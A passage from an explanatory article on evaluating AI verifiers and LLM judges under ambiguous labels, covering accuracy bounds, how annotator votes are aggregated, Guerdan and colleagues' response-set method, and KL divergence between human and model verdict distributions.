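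Removing the ambiguous statements would also have changed the ranking, putting o1 ahead before anyone corrected a label. By the same calculation, MiniCheck's score would rise from 73.4% to about 78%.

Removing ambiguous trajectories from the training data leaves only targets of 0 or 1. The verifier then has no examples that teach it to estimate 0.5, so it may give a confident verdict on an ambiguous trajectory. It also never learns the developer's conventions for borderline cases, such as whether an agent may round $5.95 to $6.

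Removing every question with a disputed answer disproportionately removes hard ones. In Guo's sample of questions about pictures, it would delete about a fifth of the dataset but two thirds of the questions that every model failed.

Removing some training data still makes sense. A verifier can learn little from a question with no valid answer, and Kwon and colleagues' verifier did better on their filtered test questions when they trained it without questions that had missing evidence. But when a trajectory gets different labels under two standards, a verifier can learn both standards from it.

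### Scores for clear and ambiguous items

A developer who keeps the ambiguous items can report scores on them separately, as Seo and colleagues do with ClearFacts and GrayFacts. Accuracy has its usual meaning on the clear items, but on the ambiguous ones a score against a single label mostly measures whether the verifier shares the labeller's convention.

Counting every ambiguous statement as correctly judged gives an upper bound on overall accuracy, and counting none gives a lower bound. By the same approximation as before, o1 is right on about 1,358 of the 1,590 clear statements, so its accuracy on all 1,749 is between 78% and 87%. MiniCheck is right on about 1,291, for a range of 74% to 83%.

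Although the ranges overlap, MiniCheck could at best finish about level with o1. Each ambiguous statement gets the same label for both verifiers, so only statements on which their verdicts differ can change the gap. Against the original labels, o1 matched about 15 ambiguous statements and MiniCheck about 49, so their verdicts can differ on at most about 64. Even if all of these favoured MiniCheck, they would only roughly cancel o1's lead of about 67 on the clear statements. Bounding the difference between two verifiers is therefore much more informative than comparing their separate ranges.

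The way developers combine human labels also changes the score. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models' labels with those of three human coders. Agreement, measured on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, was 0.08 higher on average with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders. A majority vote legitimately raises agreement by removing some individual slips, but it also hides items on which a model and one coder shared the minority view.

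Ke and colleagues use a more generous rule, counting a model's label as right if at least two of the five annotators chose it. When there are many possible labels, this rule accepts a well-supported alternative. But if the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", it accepts either one whenever the annotators split three to two, so a verifier can't lose points on the most contested items.

### When annotators would accept several verdicts

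Annotators usually have to choose one verdict, even if they would also accept another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show that these forced choices lose information. They propose asking for a *response set*, which contains every verdict the annotator considers reasonable.

Suppose 60% of annotators mark the NeurIPS answer correct and 40% mark it incorrect. Two different groups could produce this split. In the first, each annotator considers only their own verdict defensible. In the second, 20% would accept only "correct", and the other 80% find both verdicts reasonable and choose at random. Half of that 80% choose "correct", which brings the total to 60%.

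| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "correct" | 60% | 60% |
| Consider "correct" defensible | 60% | 100% |
| Consider "incorrect" defensible | 40% | 80% |

A cautious developer might reject any answer that at least half of the annotators could reasonably call incorrect. This rule rejects the answer for the second group but not for the first, and the developer can't tell from the votes alone which group they have. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the instructions specify how to resolve every case where both verdicts are reasonable, for example by choosing a "maybe" option.

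They then tested how much this matters for choosing a model judge, using eight commercial models and 11 tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. Each model answered every item ten times in both formats. For each measure of agreement with people, the researchers picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it reproduced human decisions when filtering outputs and estimating how common a property is.

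On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The models resolved ambiguity differently, so two judges that would accept the same verdicts could still make different forced choices.

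The human response sets in this experiment came from a model, because the original datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers varied the chance that a person who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. Below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure selected judges nearly as good as those selected with response sets. The 30% loss is therefore a concern for contested tasks, and should be much smaller for most clear factual questions.

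Guerdan and colleagues recommend resolving ambiguous cases in the labeling instructions where possible and collecting response sets for the rest. If a developer already has forced-choice labels, people can label some items in both formats. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to estimate how the two formats relate and to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing the whole distribution of verdicts with a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

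$$D = \sum_v h_v\log\frac{h_v}{m_v}$$

Here $h_v$ is the share of people who choose verdict $v$ and $m_v$ is the model's share. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between "correct" and "incorrect". A judge that splits 70 to 30 has a divergence of 0.02, while one that splits 99 to 1 has a divergence of 1.18. Comparing only majority verdicts would score the two judges equally, even though the second gives a share of just 1% to a verdict that 40% of people chose.
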